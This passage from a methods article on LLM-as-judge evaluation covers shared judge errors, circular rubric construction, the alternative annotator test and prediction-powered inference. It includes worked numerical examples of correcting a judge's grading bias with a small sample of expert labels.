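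High agreement between judges can be a sign that they share errors. Two judges that are each right 80 per cent of the time agree on 68 per cent of yes-or-no questions if their errors are independent. If they make the same errors, they agree on every question but are still right only 80 per cent of the time. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judge models agree more with each other but not with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared candidate judges for a dental hygiene coach and acknowledged that such comparisons can't establish whether any of them is correct.

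Using models from several companies helps, but perhaps less than it seems to. Each model in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria, but scored only about 80 on macro-F1 against human experts. The two comparisons used different measures and different answers, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but models trained on much the same text probably share some mistakes.

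Circularity can also be less obvious, as it was when Gemini-3-Pro both wrote and applied the reference reasons in Lai and colleagues' study. In *JHealthBench-L*, the main grader, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the 18 models under test. Hisada and colleagues had checked it against physicians, and when they regraded nine of the models with a Gemini model, the overall effect of adapting the rubrics was nearly the same. They also had GPT-5.5 draft the adapted criteria. Specialists adopted 81 per cent of its proposals and rewrote only 4 per cent of the criteria from scratch. An expert-approved rubric may therefore contain a good deal of a model's judgement.

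### Testing a judge before relying on it

Evidence that a model can judge answers in one field doesn't automatically apply to another. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to check answers against rubrics in medicine, law, finance and writing. They cited HealthBench's results as support, but those results cover only medicine. They also had people review 100 items from the four fields, and the reviewers upheld 92 per cent of the labels, but that is only about 25 items per field on average.

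The test answers should resemble those that the judge will grade. They should include answers from trained policies, since GPT-4o-mini's faults became much more frequent as training went on. They should also include borderline answers, because an easy sample can make a judge look better than it is. Physicians in the HealthBench data mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but split over borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. A developer can therefore get more consistent expert labels by stating, for example, the patient's age and other medicines.

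At least two experts should label the same items, so that the developer knows how much agreement to expect. *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026) did this before choosing a judge. Its two experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 and differed by about 11 points on average.

With three or more experts, the developer can use the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025. It asks whether the judge could replace one of the experts. Leave out expert $j$ and compare both $j$ and the judge with the remaining experts on every item. Let $\rho_f$ be the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as $j$ does, and $\rho_h$ the share on which $j$ matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge wins against $j$ if a statistical test shows that

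$$\rho_f > \rho_h-\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts. The developer repeats this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three pharmacists and a model judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers. With the first pharmacist left out, $\rho_f$ is 0.82 for the model and $\rho_h$ is 0.90 for that pharmacist. The model is 0.08 behind, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the gap is very probably smaller than 0.2 (p ≈ 0.01 before the correction). With 40 pairs and similar shares, the result would be inconclusive.

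The test compares the judge and the pharmacist with the same experts, which avoids the unfair comparison with settled labels. But an allowance of 0.2 is generous. A judge could pass and still overrate one policy by several points, enough to reverse a close comparison. The test also measures how closely the judge matches the experts, so a judge that makes the same mistakes will pass.

### Correcting many grades with a few expert ones

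The previous section's formula for correcting a cheap grader's bias is an example of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023 to combine many model predictions with a few reliable labels.

Suppose the judge grades 5,000 of a policy's answers as acceptable or not, and 62 per cent pass. Experts and the judge both grade another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same policy. The judge passes 60 per cent of these and the experts 52 per cent. The judge is therefore too generous by about 8 points, and the corrected estimate is

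$$\hat w=0.62+(0.52-0.60)=0.54$$

The standard error depends on how much the judge and the experts differ from item to item. If they agree on 80 per cent of the shared answers, the difference between their grades has a variance of $0.20-0.08^2\approx 0.194$, and so

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.194}{200}+\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{5{,}000}}\approx 0.032$$

The 200 expert grades alone would give an estimate of 0.52 with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.52\times 0.48/200}\approx 0.035$. Without the judge, experts would need to grade about 246 answers to reduce the standard error to 0.032, so the judge's 5,000 grades replace only about 46 expert grades.

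The developer can get a more precise estimate by giving the judge less weight. The best weight here is about 0.59, which changes the estimate to $0.52+0.59\times(0.62-0.60)\approx 0.53$ and reduces the standard error to about 0.028. The judge then adds the equivalent of about 108 expert grades, or 18 hours of a pharmacist's time at ten minutes per grade. Grading more answers with the same judge would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would raise that to only about 115 grades.

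Without the correction, the judge's figure of 62 per cent would look far more certain. Its standard error is 0.7 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 61 to 63 per cent, but this interval does not account for the judge's bias.

The correction works only if the shared answers are a random sample. If experts read only the answers that the judge was unsure about, the measured bias won't apply to the rest. The bias can also change with the policy, especially when the same judge supplied the reward. Suppose the judge and the experts both passed 50 per cent of the starting policy's answers. Going by the judge's grades alone, the policy improved by 12 points after training, but with the corrected estimate of 0.54 it improved by only 4 points. A developer who had measured the judge's bias on the starting policy would have found none and reported the full 12 points, so experts have to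 grade a fresh sample from each trained policy.
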